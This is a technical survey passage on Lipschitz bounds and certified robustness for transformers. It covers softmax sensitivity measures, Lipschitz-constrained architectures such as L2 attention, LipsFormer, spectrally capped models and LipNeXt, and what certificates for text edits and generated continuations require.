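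Those rows were probably short. In a row of 50 tokens with the weight split between two, a random Euclidean change typically gives a ratio of only about 0.07, because it mostly points in directions that have little effect on the attention weights. With a causal mask, the second token of a text can attend to only two tokens, so a random change to its row can easily point in the steepest direction. The measurements confirm that trained models reach the limit, but they don't show how often. Because they were made by changing the scores directly, they also don't show how far a change in the model's input would move those scores.

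*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* gives a sharper formula for a particular row. If p₁ and p₂ are its two largest weights, then

p₂ ≤ ‖M(p)‖ ≤ p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

For the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the exact norm is 0.388, the formula gives 0.40, and the largest column sum is 0.5. On ImageNet photographs in ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the formula overestimated the norm by an average of 3.5 per cent, and the column sum by 85 per cent. The norm is small both when one token has nearly all the weight and when the weight is spread thinly over many tokens.

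### A bound that uses the attention pattern

The √n bound assumes the worst possible attention weights. When the input is known, so are its weights, and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* uses them to bound the local constant of one head by

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ max_i ‖M(pᵢ)‖).

X is the matrix of tokens, and P is the matrix of attention weights, with one row pᵢ for each token.

The term ‖P‖ comes from copying. It is 1 when all tokens spread their attention evenly and √n when they all attend to a single token. The rest comes from changes in the attention weights. If the tokens change by a combined length of 1, the scores change by at most ‖X‖‖A‖ through the queries and by at most the same amount through the keys. Softmax multiplies this change by at most the largest ‖M(pᵢ)‖, and applying the resulting weight changes to the tokens multiplies it by at most ‖X‖.

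Whether this improves on the √n bound depends heavily on the directions of the tokens. For 1,024 tokens of length 27.7, the terms multiplying ‖A‖ compare as follows:

| Tokens and attention | Number multiplying ‖A‖ |
|---|---|
| √n bound, any tokens and weights | 25,300 |
| Random directions, one row split equally between two tokens | 3,600 |
| All tokens in the same direction, one such row | 786,000 |
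| All tokens in the same direction, even attention everywhere | 1,540 |

On 5,000 ImageNet images of 196 tokens each, the new bound was well below both Castin and colleagues' √n bound and Hu and colleagues' older bound across the heads and layers of ViT-L.

The advantage may be smaller in a language model. The formula takes the maximum over all rows, and the second token in a causally masked text can attend to only two tokens. If it splits its attention about equally between them, the maximum is close to 1/2, however insensitive the other rows are. The bound also holds only at the given input. Certifying a radius around that input would require bounding how much P and X can change within it.

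The same paper introduces JaSMin, a penalty that lowers the sensitivity of softmax during training. Its basic version (k = 0) sums the logarithm of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) for each head's most sensitive row, across all layers. This pushes the attention weights towards one of two extremes. For example, keeping p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) below 0.16 forces a row's largest weight to be either below 0.2 or above 0.8. Another version, with k above 1, favours attention spread evenly over at least k tokens. It does not work directly with a causal mask, because the first k − 1 tokens cannot attend to k tokens.

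The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. PGD and AutoAttack search for adversarial examples, and the fractions are the largest change they may make to any pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Specformer, Hu and colleagues' method, penalises the spectral norms of the query, key and value matrices.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
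|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05% | 27.47% | 13.11% | 2.10% |
| Specformer | 90.06% | 28.08% | 12.61% | 3.05% |
| JaSMin, k = 0 | 88.83% | 32.58% | 18.90% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, k = 10 | 91.08% | 30.29% | 15.47% | 2.45% |

JaSMin helped against the weaker attack, but every model's accuracy still fell below 4 per cent under AutoAttack. The penalty may also slow learning. The softmax norm appears in the paper's bounds on the gradients of the query and key matrices, so a head whose rows are all insensitive gets only small gradients for changing where it attends.

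### An exact measure in a different norm

Emadi measures softmax sensitivity by the total amount of attention weight that can move when no score changes by more than a small amount h. To first order, the largest possible sum of absolute changes in the weights is exactly θ(p)h/τ. The temperature τ is a number that divides the scores before softmax, normally 1, and

θ(p) = 4 × the largest value of p(S)(1 − p(S)) over all sets S of tokens,

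where p(S) is the share of attention that S receives. θ is therefore largest when the tokens can be divided into two groups with equal shares.

The sum of absolute changes is a convex function of the score changes, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, where every score moves up or down by the full h. If S is the set of tokens whose scores go up, its share rises by 2h p(S)(1 − p(S))/τ and the share of the other tokens falls by the same amount. Adding the sizes of these two changes and choosing the S that maximizes the sum gives the formula.

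With the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and τ = 1, raising the first score by 0.01 and lowering the other two by 0.01 increases the first weight to 0.505 and reduces the other two by a total of 0.005. The absolute changes in the weights add up to 0.01, the same as the change in each score, so θ = 1. For two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the same kind of change in the scores shifts the weights by only 0.0036 in total, so θ = 0.36.

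This measure can disagree sharply with the Euclidean norm of the same Jacobian:

| Attention weights | Euclidean norm ‖M(p)‖ | θ(p) |
|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.001 on each of 100 others | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal on 1,024 tokens | 0.001 | 1 |

When attention is spread equally over 1,024 tokens, its weights are almost as insensitive to the scores as possible if both changes are measured by Euclidean length. They are as sensitive as possible if the score change is measured by its largest entry and the weight change by the sum of its absolute values. For example, if half the scores rise by 0.01 and half fall by 0.01, the score change has a Euclidean length of 0.32 and the weight change has a length of only 0.0003. The largest score change is 0.01, and the absolute weight changes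 also add up to 0.01. A claim that attention is sensitive or insensitive to its scores therefore means little unless it specifies the norm.

θ is the relevant factor for bounds in the worst-token norm. At a known input, it multiplies the part of Emadi's attention bound that comes from changes in the weights. For the head with a bound of 193 in the 12-layer example, the local version is 1 + 192θ, where θ is the largest value over all rows. This is 192 for θ = 0.995 and 70 for θ = 0.36.

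### Attention during early training

Finding θ exactly for a long row is a hard combinatorial problem, a version of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Emadi instead sorts the weights, adds them up from the largest down, and uses the running total closest to 1/2. For the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.96, but the true θ is 1 because 0.4 and 0.1 sum to 1/2. Emadi calls the result a certificate, but it is only a guaranteed lower bound on θ and does not give a robustness radius.

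Emadi checked the exact identity on rows of 8 and 16 tokens by trying every possible set, and its two sides agreed to within one part in 10^13. On these rows, the lower limit was at most about 0.11 below the true θ.

Emadi then trained three pre-LN models on web text, each with 774 million parameters and a different random start. Every ten updates, Emadi sampled 512 rows of attention weights from each of three layers, one near the input, one in the middle and one at the end. The sampling pooled the heads and excluded the first 16 positions, where few tokens are visible.

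Attention became much more concentrated over the run. Its entropy, on a scale where 1 means equal weights, fell from 0.987 to 0.726, and the largest weight in each row rose from 0.010 to 0.174 on average. Yet the median lower bound on θ stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer at every check.

Most of this stability follows from the definition of θ. Emadi proves that θ is at least 1 minus the square of the largest weight, so a row whose largest weight is 0.174 has a θ of at least 0.97, whatever the model has learned. Only a row with more than half its weight on one token can have a θ below 0.75.

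Some rows did become that concentrated. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the lower limit fell to between 0.26 and 0.58 by the end, depending on the run. These values correspond to largest weights of about 0.93 and 0.82 under Emadi's formula for rows with a dominant token. The insensitive rows don't reduce the bound, though, because it depends on the most sensitive row in each head.

A high θ does not show that training succeeded, either. Two of Emadi's three post-LN runs stopped learning early and kept nearly equal attention weights, yet the post-LN models ended with an even higher average median θ of 0.99999.

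The runs lasted only 2,000 updates, a quarter of them warm-up, and covered 131 million tokens. The final average loss was 4.51, a perplexity of about 91. Emadi makes no claim about fully trained models, which often have attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention from many others. A row with 95 per cent of its weight on a sink has a θ of 0.19, so the median θ could be much lower later in training.

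### Whole models and the remaining gap

Power iteration works the same way for a whole language model, from the input embeddings to the scores. The result includes the effects of every normalisation slope, the residual connections and any cancellation between layers. Finding the local slope of the winner's lead over a single rival answer needs no iteration. One backward pass gives the gradient of that lead, and the gradient's length is the exact local slope.

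*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* reports local Lipschitz constants for the whole ViT-B model, measured by power iteration at every CIFAR-100 test image. The measurements start after the layer that turns image patches into vectors. JaSMin reduced the constants considerably, while Specformer hardly changed their average. Specformer penalises spectral norms that appear directly in the proven bounds, so a method designed to reduce a bound does not necessarily make a model less sensitive on real inputs. The experiment covers an image classifier and does not estimate the corresponding constant for a language model.

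The gap between a proven bound and the largest measured value has two possible causes. The bound may be larger than the true Lipschitz constant, or the true constant may occur at an input that nobody has tried. The ratio between bound and measurement is the product of these two factors:

bound / measurement = (bound / true constant) × (true constant / measurement).

Measurements on text cannot separate them, because the true constant is unknown.

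A deliberately constructed input can show how loose a Lipschitz bound is. For the attention head whose true constant lies between 2,170 and 3,330, the upper bound is at most about 1.5 times too large. If that head had a local constant of 50 on ordinary text, the bound would be about 67 times the measurement. The true constant would itself be at least 43 times the measurement, because the text did not include the inputs to which the head is most sensitive.

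For the 12-layer stack with unit spectral norms, the constructed weights have a true constant of at least 5 × 10^86, so looseness in the bound explains at most about 14 of the 101 orders of magnitude. The looseness could be far greater for trained weights, which need not align as the constructed ones do. The choice of norm matters little at this scale, since it changes the constant by at most a factor of 32 for 1,024 tokens.

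More measurements on ordinary text would do little to settle how large the true Lipschitz constant is. In the 12-layer example, the scores for any two inputs differ by at most 55.4, so along a straight path they could keep changing in one direction at a rate of 10^86 only over a distance of less than 10^−84. A sample of texts would almost certainly miss a region that thin, even if the model had many of them. A targeted search has a better chance, but Castin and colleagues' gradient ascent did poorly even on a single attention layer, so failing to find such a region is weak evidence that the true constant is small.

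## Transformers trained to have a small Lipschitz bound

Researchers can build a transformer that satisfies a small Lipschitz bound from the start, instead of analysing an ordinary one after training. They have to replace the parts whose slope has no useful limit and keep the weight matrices small throughout training, because every bound grows with the norms of those matrices. The resulting network differs from a standard pre-LN transformer, and the main question is how much the small bound reduces accuracy.

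### L2 attention

Dot-product attention is steep when a token spreads its weight over others that lie far apart. Kim and colleagues prevent this by scoring tokens by distance:

sᵢⱼ = −‖W_Q xᵢ − W_K xⱼ‖² / √d_h

A distant token then gets exponentially little weight. For the same three tokens 0, R and −R, with every matrix equal to 1, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is 1.42 for R = 1 and almost exactly 1 for R = 10, and never exceeds 1.65. With dot products, the slope was 67 for R = 10 and grew without limit as R increased.

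The layer needs two restrictions. First, the query and key matrices must be equal, so that each token's score for itself is 0, the highest possible. If W_K were −W_Q, a token at R would give equal scores to tokens at 0 and −2R, and the slope would again grow like R². Second, each head must multiply its output by W_Q W_Qᵀ/√d_h. Tokens can move far apart in a direction that the query matrix maps to zero without changing their scores, so this multiplication removes such directions from the output.

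A crowd of distant tokens can still attract some weight. Suppose the other n − 1 tokens all lie at a scaled squared distance u from token i. The weighted average of the squared distances is then (n − 1)ue^(−u) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−u)). Its largest value over u is the number x that solves x e^(x+1) = n − 1, which is 4.44 for 1,024 tokens and only 10.5 for a million. Kim and colleagues' bound in the token-sum norm is

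√(n/d_h) (4x + 1) ‖W_O‖ √(Σ_h ‖W_Q‖²‖W_V‖²),

which grows like √n log n. They also prove a version for masked attention.

For 1,024 tokens, 12 heads of width 64 and unit spectral norms, the formula gives 260. The corresponding bound for dot-product attention on normalised tokens is about 11,100. Part of the difference comes from the extra multiplication, which makes each head's output up to eight times smaller. Undoing this reduction would raise the L2 bound from 260 to about 2,080.

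The larger gain is that L2 attention needs no limit on token size, so a model can drop layer normalisation and its slope of 316. These two changes reduce the bound for the 12-layer example from 10^101 to about 10^33, still far too large for a certificate.

### Cosine attention and CenterNorm

LipsFormer, an image transformer that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces more of the architecture. It swaps layer normalisation for CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean and applies a learned scale γ and a shift, so its slope is at most max|γ|. Because CenterNorm doesn't cap token size, LipsFormer also divides each query and key by its own length before taking the dot product. The score is then a constant τ times the cosine of the angle between the query and key.

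This division brings back the problem that CenterNorm removed. To avoid dividing by zero, the layer divides by √(‖q‖² + ε), and the slope of that step is 1/√ε when the query is zero. Newhouse and colleagues point out that LipsFormer's official code sets ε to zero, which may rule out any finite bound. Their own version uses ε = 10^−6, so the slope can reach 1,000.

LipsFormer's theorem bounds one attention layer by

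(2ν/√ε) (N(N − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (N − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + N‖W_V‖),

where ν scales the output. With unit norms, ν = 1, τ = 12 and N = 128, this is about 3.9 × 10^8. Newhouse and colleagues took N = 128 from the width of a head. The factor N(N − 1) looks more like a count of tokens, though, and for N = 1,024 the result would be about 64 times larger.

LipsFormer normalises its weights only at the start of training, so its bound depends on how training changes them. When Newhouse and colleagues trained their version as a 145-million-parameter language model, the final weights gave a bound of 2 × 10^129.

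### Averaged residuals and smaller scores

An ordinary residual connection doubles the bound even when its block has a constant of only 1. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average instead, which they take from earlier work by Large and colleagues. With N residual connections, each step computes

(1 − 1/N) x + (1/N) block(x).

If the block has the constant L, the step has a constant of at most 1 − 1/N + L/N. For L = 1 this is exactly 1, so the bound does not grow however many steps there are. For larger L it grows, but more slowly than with ordinary residuals:

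| Constant of each block | 24 ordinary residual steps | 24 averaged steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10^48 | 10^17 |

Averaging also weakens the signal. After 24 steps, the direct path carries (23/24)^24, or 36 per cent, of the original embedding, and each block contributes at most one twenty-fourth of its output.

Large and colleagues divide the attention scores by d_h instead of √d_h so that attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The usual √d_h suits queries and keys that point in random directions. When their entries have variance 1, their dot product typically has size √d_h, but it is d_h if they line up perfectly.

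Newhouse and colleagues measure size by the largest root-mean-square value of any token, as in the worst-token norm. Let q, k and v stand for the largest such sizes of the queries, keys and values. When these vectors change by amounts of size Δq, Δk and Δv, the output of one head changes by at most

Δv + v(kΔq + qΔk).

If q, k and v are all at most 1, the output changes by at most Δq + Δk + Δv. When the weight matrices have norm 1, a change of size h in the tokens can change q, k and v by up to h each, for a total of 3h. The layer therefore multiplies its output by 1/3.

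This argument covers a single head. In a model with H heads, each head's own matrices must satisfy the norm limits. If only the joint matrices satisfy them, one head's queries can have a root-mean-square size of √H, and the calculated bound can be too small.

The smaller scores restrict what attention can do. With q and k at most 1, every score lies between −1 and 1, so one token can receive at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a text of 1,024 tokens, no token can get more than about 0.7 per cent of the attention. Such a head cannot look up one particular earlier word, which attention heads in language models often have to do. Sharper attention requires larger query and key matrices, which raise the bound.

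### Keeping the weights small

Newhouse and colleagues impose a cap σ_max on the rescaled spectral norm of each weight matrix after every training step. They compared several ways of doing this:

- Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, which also shrinks the singular values that were already small.
- Spectral hammer finds the largest singular value and sets it to the cap. Several singular values can grow in one step, so the method does not guarantee the cap.
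- Spectral soft cap applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all singular values at once. For α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7 per cent and one of 0.1 by only 0.0003 per cent.
- Spectral hard cap approximates the exact operation of cutting every singular value off at the cap.

Soft and hard capping avoid a slow singular value decomposition by applying an odd polynomial to the weight matrix W. Such a polynomial, built from products such as WWᵀW, changes the singular values without changing the singular vectors.

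Muon, a recent optimiser, makes the singular values of each weight update nearly equal, so the update's spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay is then enough to cap the spectral norm of the weights. Decay with strength λ shrinks a norm w to (1 − λη)w, and the update adds at most η, so the norm cannot grow past 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. The more common optimiser AdamW does not limit the spectral norm of its updates, so this argument does not apply to it.

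In a sweep of about 2,400 small models, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, both for image classifiers and for transformers trained on Shakespeare. In one pair of simple image classifiers, both about 45 per cent accurate, the AdamW model had a bound of 7,619 and the capped Muon model had a bound of 15.2. The capped model also stayed more accurate under adversarial attack as the permitted change to the image grew. This is evidence of real robustness at small scale, but the models tested were fully connected networks, not transformers.

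### Calculating the bound

Without layer normalisation, nothing resets the size of the tokens, so Newhouse and colleagues calculate the bound in two steps.

The first step finds a cap X on token size at each layer, starting with X = 1 for the embeddings. An attention block multiplies token size by at most ‖W_V‖‖W_O‖/3. The model divides GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, so a feed-forward block multiplies token size by at most ‖W_in‖‖W_out‖/1.1289. Each residual step averages the cap on the block's output with the incoming cap.

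The second step bounds the slopes. For attention the bound is

(‖W_O‖/3) × max(1, v × max(q, k)) × (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖),

where v, q and k are at most X times the norms of their matrices. If every matrix has norm c and cX is at least 1, this equals c⁴X².

For c = 16, the first attention block has a bound of 65,536. By the end of the first layer, the cap on token size has risen to 47, so the second attention block has a bound of 1.4 × 10^8. By the twelfth layer, the cap on token size is above 10^18 and the attention bound is above 10^41. Multiplying the bounds of all 24 residual steps gives about 10^274, compared with a published bound of 10^264 for the model with c = 16. For c = 8, the same calculation gives 10^137, compared with a published 10^134 for spectral normalisation.

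About 220 of the 274 orders of magnitude come from the growing upper limit on token size. If RMSNorm with γ = 1 and ε = 10^−5 preceded every block, the size of each block's input would stay at or below 1, but the normalisation could multiply each block's slope by up to 316, giving a bound of about 10^114. Dropping normalisation therefore makes the provable bound much worse for weights this large, and helps only when the weights are small enough to keep the tokens from growing.

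Newhouse and colleagues also make a small error in the feed-forward block's bound. The rescaled GELU has a maximum slope of 1, so the block's bound is ‖W_in‖‖W_out‖, but they divide by 1.1289 again. Over 12 layers, this lowers the computed bound by at most a factor of 4.3. For a bound near 10, the correction is about 6 per cent.

### Results on text

Newhouse and colleagues obtained the most encouraging result with a small model, a three-layer transformer of width 256 trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it predicted 60 per cent of characters correctly and reached a validation loss of 1.29. A model with a bound of 6.02 reached 1.20. The public baseline has a loss of 1.47 despite being deeper and trained for longer, but Newhouse and colleagues warn that it may not have been carefully tuned. Their training relied on halving the learning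 rate at each successive residual layer, moving from the output towards the input, and they do not know why this was necessary.

The next experiment used a model with 145 million parameters and ordinary web text. The baseline was well tuned because it came from a public contest to train a GPT-2-like model as quickly as possible.

| Model | Weight cap | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
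|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10^105 | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05 (a perplexity of about 156), compared with 3.28 (about 27) for the baseline. The last model in the table matched the baseline's loss but needed 2.8 billion training tokens instead of 0.7 billion. The table has no model with a bound between 10 and 10^105, so it does not show where most of the accuracy is lost. The comparison with LipsFormer is also rough, because its recipe comes from computer vision and skips each residual block half the time during training.

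The models with capped weights trained stably without layer normalisation, query-key normalisation or a limit on the final scores, while the same architecture without the caps diverged. None of the bounds applies to a standard pre-LN model, because the capped models have no normalisation, average their residuals and use smaller attention scores.

Even the bound of 10 gives only a small certified radius, because it limits the root-mean-square change in the scores over the whole vocabulary, while a certificate requires a limit on the change in individual scores. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, converting from one to the other multiplies the bound by 224. A margin of 5 then gives a radius of about 0.0016 in the worst-token norm, while two unrelated embeddings of root-mean-square size 1 are about 1.4 apart. For the Shakespeare model, with 65 characters and a bound of 2, the same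 margin would give a radius of 0.22. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified radii for either model.

Rescaling the scores can also easily make the bound small, but it doesn't change the certificates, which depend only on the ratio of margin to bound. For example, dividing all the scores by 1,000 divides both the bound and every margin by 1,000.

### Why small activations do not prove small slopes

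Newhouse and colleagues argue that the bound of 10^264 is probably loose because the model operates far from its worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The size calculation allows values of about 10^20 in the last layer, so it is certainly very loose for ordinary text.

Replacing the cap with the measured size, a root mean square of at most 160 for every token in the batch, stops the attention bounds from growing with depth. The same formulas then limit the local Lipschitz constant on that batch to about 10^107, compared with 10^264 under the cap. This bound still gives almost no information about the true slope, and it holds only at the texts in the batch. A certificate would need a proof that the activations stay small throughout a region around each text.

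A function can have small outputs and still change very quickly. The function sin(1,000,000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches a million. Layer normalisation also keeps its outputs small, but its slope can be 316.

The comparison with the baseline is even less informative. The baseline normalises its residual stream before each block, and this normalisation is less steep when activations are larger, so a value of 148,480 does not indicate high sensitivity. The capped models also average each block's output into the stream, which keeps activations small by design. Power iteration would measure the slopes directly.

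### Certified image classifiers

Lipschitz training has gone further in vision, where small changes to pixel values are a natural threat. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) lists several attempts to certify vision transformers. CertViT (2023) starts from pre-trained models, and LipShiFT (2025) mixes image patches by shifting features between neighbours.

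LipNeXt is the largest of these certified models and contains no attention at all. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, chose to avoid it because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Their network combines four operations:

- Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, mix the features at each position.
- A shift moves some features one position left, right, up or down, wrapping around at the edges.
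- The activation function replaces some coordinates by their absolute values and leaves the rest alone.
- The last pooling step takes the Euclidean length of each feature over all positions.

Each operation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too, at any depth. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied to one channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. No other distance-preserving convolution of this kind would therefore offer more than the shift does.

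The composition rule also gives a much tighter bound when the matrices are orthogonal. The rule overestimates when one layer's direction of greatest stretch doesn't match the next layer's, but an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector and so has no such direction. The capped language models shrink vectors at several points, including the averaged residuals, the factor of 1/3 and the rescaled GELU, so their true slopes may be well below even a bound of 10.

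Ordinary gradient steps would destroy orthogonality, so Hu and colleagues multiply each matrix by another orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a small antisymmetric one. At normal learning rates, two to four terms of the exponential series are usually enough, and a full correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error. This method made it practical to train models with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

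| Model | Parameters | Certified radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
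| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The radii are Euclidean distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by about 0.7 of a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A change of the same length can also take one colour of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum.

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt certifies 8.2 percentage points more images than LiResNet. At the smaller radius, its lead over BRONet is 3.6 points without extra data but only 0.5 when BRONet also trains on generated images. Doubling the parameters from one to two billion added only about one point. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, increasing the parameters from 64 to 256 million raised plain accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues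 attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated training images largely fixed it.

LipNeXt shows that a model with billions of parameters can have a Lipschitz bound of 1, but not that such a model can include attention or that the method would work for language. In language, a word may depend on one particular word hundreds of positions earlier, whereas each LipNeXt layer passes information only between neighbouring positions, though the range grows with depth. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to making training stable.

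### What Lipschitz transformers can represent

Furuya and colleagues prove that one family of transformers with small Lipschitz constants can approximate a very broad class of functions. Each layer in this family takes a small step of gradient descent, so it subtracts its update where an ordinary residual connection would add it. The poor accuracy of the model with a bound of 10 therefore need not mean that transformers with small constants cannot represent complicated functions.

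The feed-forward step is

F(x) = x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The step's Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where the diagonal matrix D has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖². If τ is at most 2/‖W‖², the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, so the step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The composition rule gives 1 + τ‖W‖², which can be as large as 3, because it adds the norms of the two terms regardless of the minus sign. With a bound of 3 per step, it gives 2.8 × 10^11 over 24 steps instead of 1.

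The attention step moves a query token x according to a set of context tokens yⱼ:

x − η Σⱼ pⱼ Ayⱼ, with weights pⱼ proportional to exp(x · Ayⱼ).

The step must use the same matrix A for both scores and values, so that the derivative of the sum with respect to x is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. This covariance made ordinary attention steep, but here the derivative of the step is the identity minus η times the covariance. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest ‖Ayⱼ‖², the step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the query. For a query at 0, context tokens at 0, R and −R, and A = 1, the largest allowed η gives a slope of −1/3 for every R.

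Keeping the Lipschitz bound small also limits the effect of attention. When the longest vector Ayⱼ has length 100, η is at most 0.0002, so attention can move the query by at most 0.02.

The constant of 1 applies only when the context stays fixed. If the context changes, the output changes by at most a finite constant times the distance between the old and new contexts. Furuya and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average movement of tokens that turns one context into the other. Changing a word changes both its own query and the context of other tokens, so the model as a whole need not have a constant of 1.

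The main theorem concerns functions that take a context and a query in a bounded region and return one number. If such a function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the query and at most C in the context, then for any error ε > 0, some transformer built from these steps stays within ε of the function everywhere and satisfies the same two bounds. The result holds for contexts of any length.

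The proof first builds networks that match the function at any two chosen points, then combines them by taking maxima and minima. This works because the maximum or minimum of two networks in the family is also in the family. Vectors have no natural order from which to take a maximum, so the proof does not extend directly to functions with several outputs, such as language models, which return tens of thousands of scores.

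The limit of 1 in the query is less restrictive than it seems, since dividing a function with a larger Lipschitz constant by that constant brings it within the limit. Small Lipschitz constants therefore do not by themselves prevent a network from computing complicated scalar functions. But the theorem covers Furuya and colleagues' architecture, not the capped transformers of Newhouse and colleagues, and it gives no useful limit on how many layers or neurons a good approximation needs. It also does not show that gradient descent would find the right weights. Training can fail even when a suitable network exists, and results for the capped language models depended heavily on the optimiser and the learning rates.

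The theorem also doesn't directly provide a certificate. The approximating networks begin and end with linear maps whose norms have no limit, and Furuya and colleagues keep only the networks whose overall Lipschitz constant is small enough. Multiplying the norms of such a network's layers could still give a large bound. The permitted step size in each attention layer also depends on the region its inputs can reach, which Furuya and colleagues say is difficult to estimate precisely. They suggest designing attention layers with explicit bounds that are easier to compute. *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, an anonymous conference submission they cite, takes a related approach that also starts from gradient flows.

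## What certificates for language models must cover and which have been obtained

A Lipschitz certificate covers a ball of embedding vectors, but users and attackers change text. Replacing a word moves a token's embedding by a fixed distance, and the points in between do not correspond to any text. If the ball is too small to reach any other token's embedding, the certificate does not cover any change of wording.

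### Embedding distance and changes of text

Suppose a swap moves a token's embedding by a distance D. The certified radius, margin/(√2 L), covers the swap only if

L ≤ margin / (√2 D).

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of D. It certifies changes of up to 0.001 or 0.002 in every coordinate, which it puts at 3 to 7 per cent of the nearest token swap. The largest coordinate change in the nearest swap is therefore about 0.03. At width 768, such a swap has a Euclidean length between 0.03 and 0.83, or about 0.25 if the coordinate changes are roughly normally distributed. For comparison, two unrelated embeddings drawn with the usual initial standard deviation of 0.02 are about 0.78 apart.

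| Change to cover | Euclidean distance | Largest permissible L for a margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest swap, shortest possible | 0.03 | 118 |
| Nearest swap, roughly normal coordinates | 0.25 | 14 |
| Swap of unrelated tokens | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| Four such swaps at once | 1.57 | 2.3 |

The 12-layer example with unit spectral norms had a complete bound of 3.3 × 10^103.

A ball that does reach another token's embedding also contains infinitely many points that no text produces, and the proof has to cover them too. For a single swap, running the model on the changed text is simpler and gives an exact answer. A 20-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million single swaps, few enough to check with a small model. Combinations of swaps are hard to check because there are so many. If each of the 20 tokens has ten acceptable synonyms, there are 11^20 versions of the text, or about 7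 × 10^20.

Insertions and deletions do not fit into a ball, because the original and edited texts have tables with different numbers of rows, so their difference is undefined. Padding the shorter text doesn't help much, because deleting the first word moves every later token one place to the left and changes almost every row. Even a word swap can change the length, for example when a three-token word replaces a one-token word.

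Luo and colleagues recommend the Levenshtein distance, the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. They describe LipsLev, a 2024 method by Rocamora and colleagues for training convolutional text classifiers whose margin changes by at most 1 per edit. A margin of 2.5 then certifies every text within two edits. The inequality in the review compares one class's score on the first text with another class's score on the second, but it has to concern the margin, because otherwise two identical texts would force all the scores to be equal. The edit count is only loosely related to meaning. Changing "now" to "not" takes one edit, while changing "film" to "movie" takes five.

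### Generated text

A language model makes one decision per token, whereas a classifier makes one per text. Suppose the model writes greedily, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and L is a Lipschitz bound on the map from the prompt's embeddings to the scores at every step. Then step k, with margin m_k, has radius r_k = m_k/(√2 L).

If the change to the prompt is smaller than r₁, the first token stays the same. The second step then receives the same first token after the changed prompt, so its choice also stays the same if the change is smaller than r₂. Repeating this argument proves the whole continuation stable, but only for changes smaller than the smallest radius. With L = 10 and margins of 5, 3, 0.02 and 6, the four radii are 0.35, 0.21, 0.0014 and 0.42, so the certified radius for the continuation is 0.0014.

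Long answers make a near-tie almost unavoidable. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of a margin below 0.02, a 500-token answer has only a 0.7 per cent chance of containing no such step. The near-tie may be harmless, such as one between "big" and "large", but the certificate cannot account for that.

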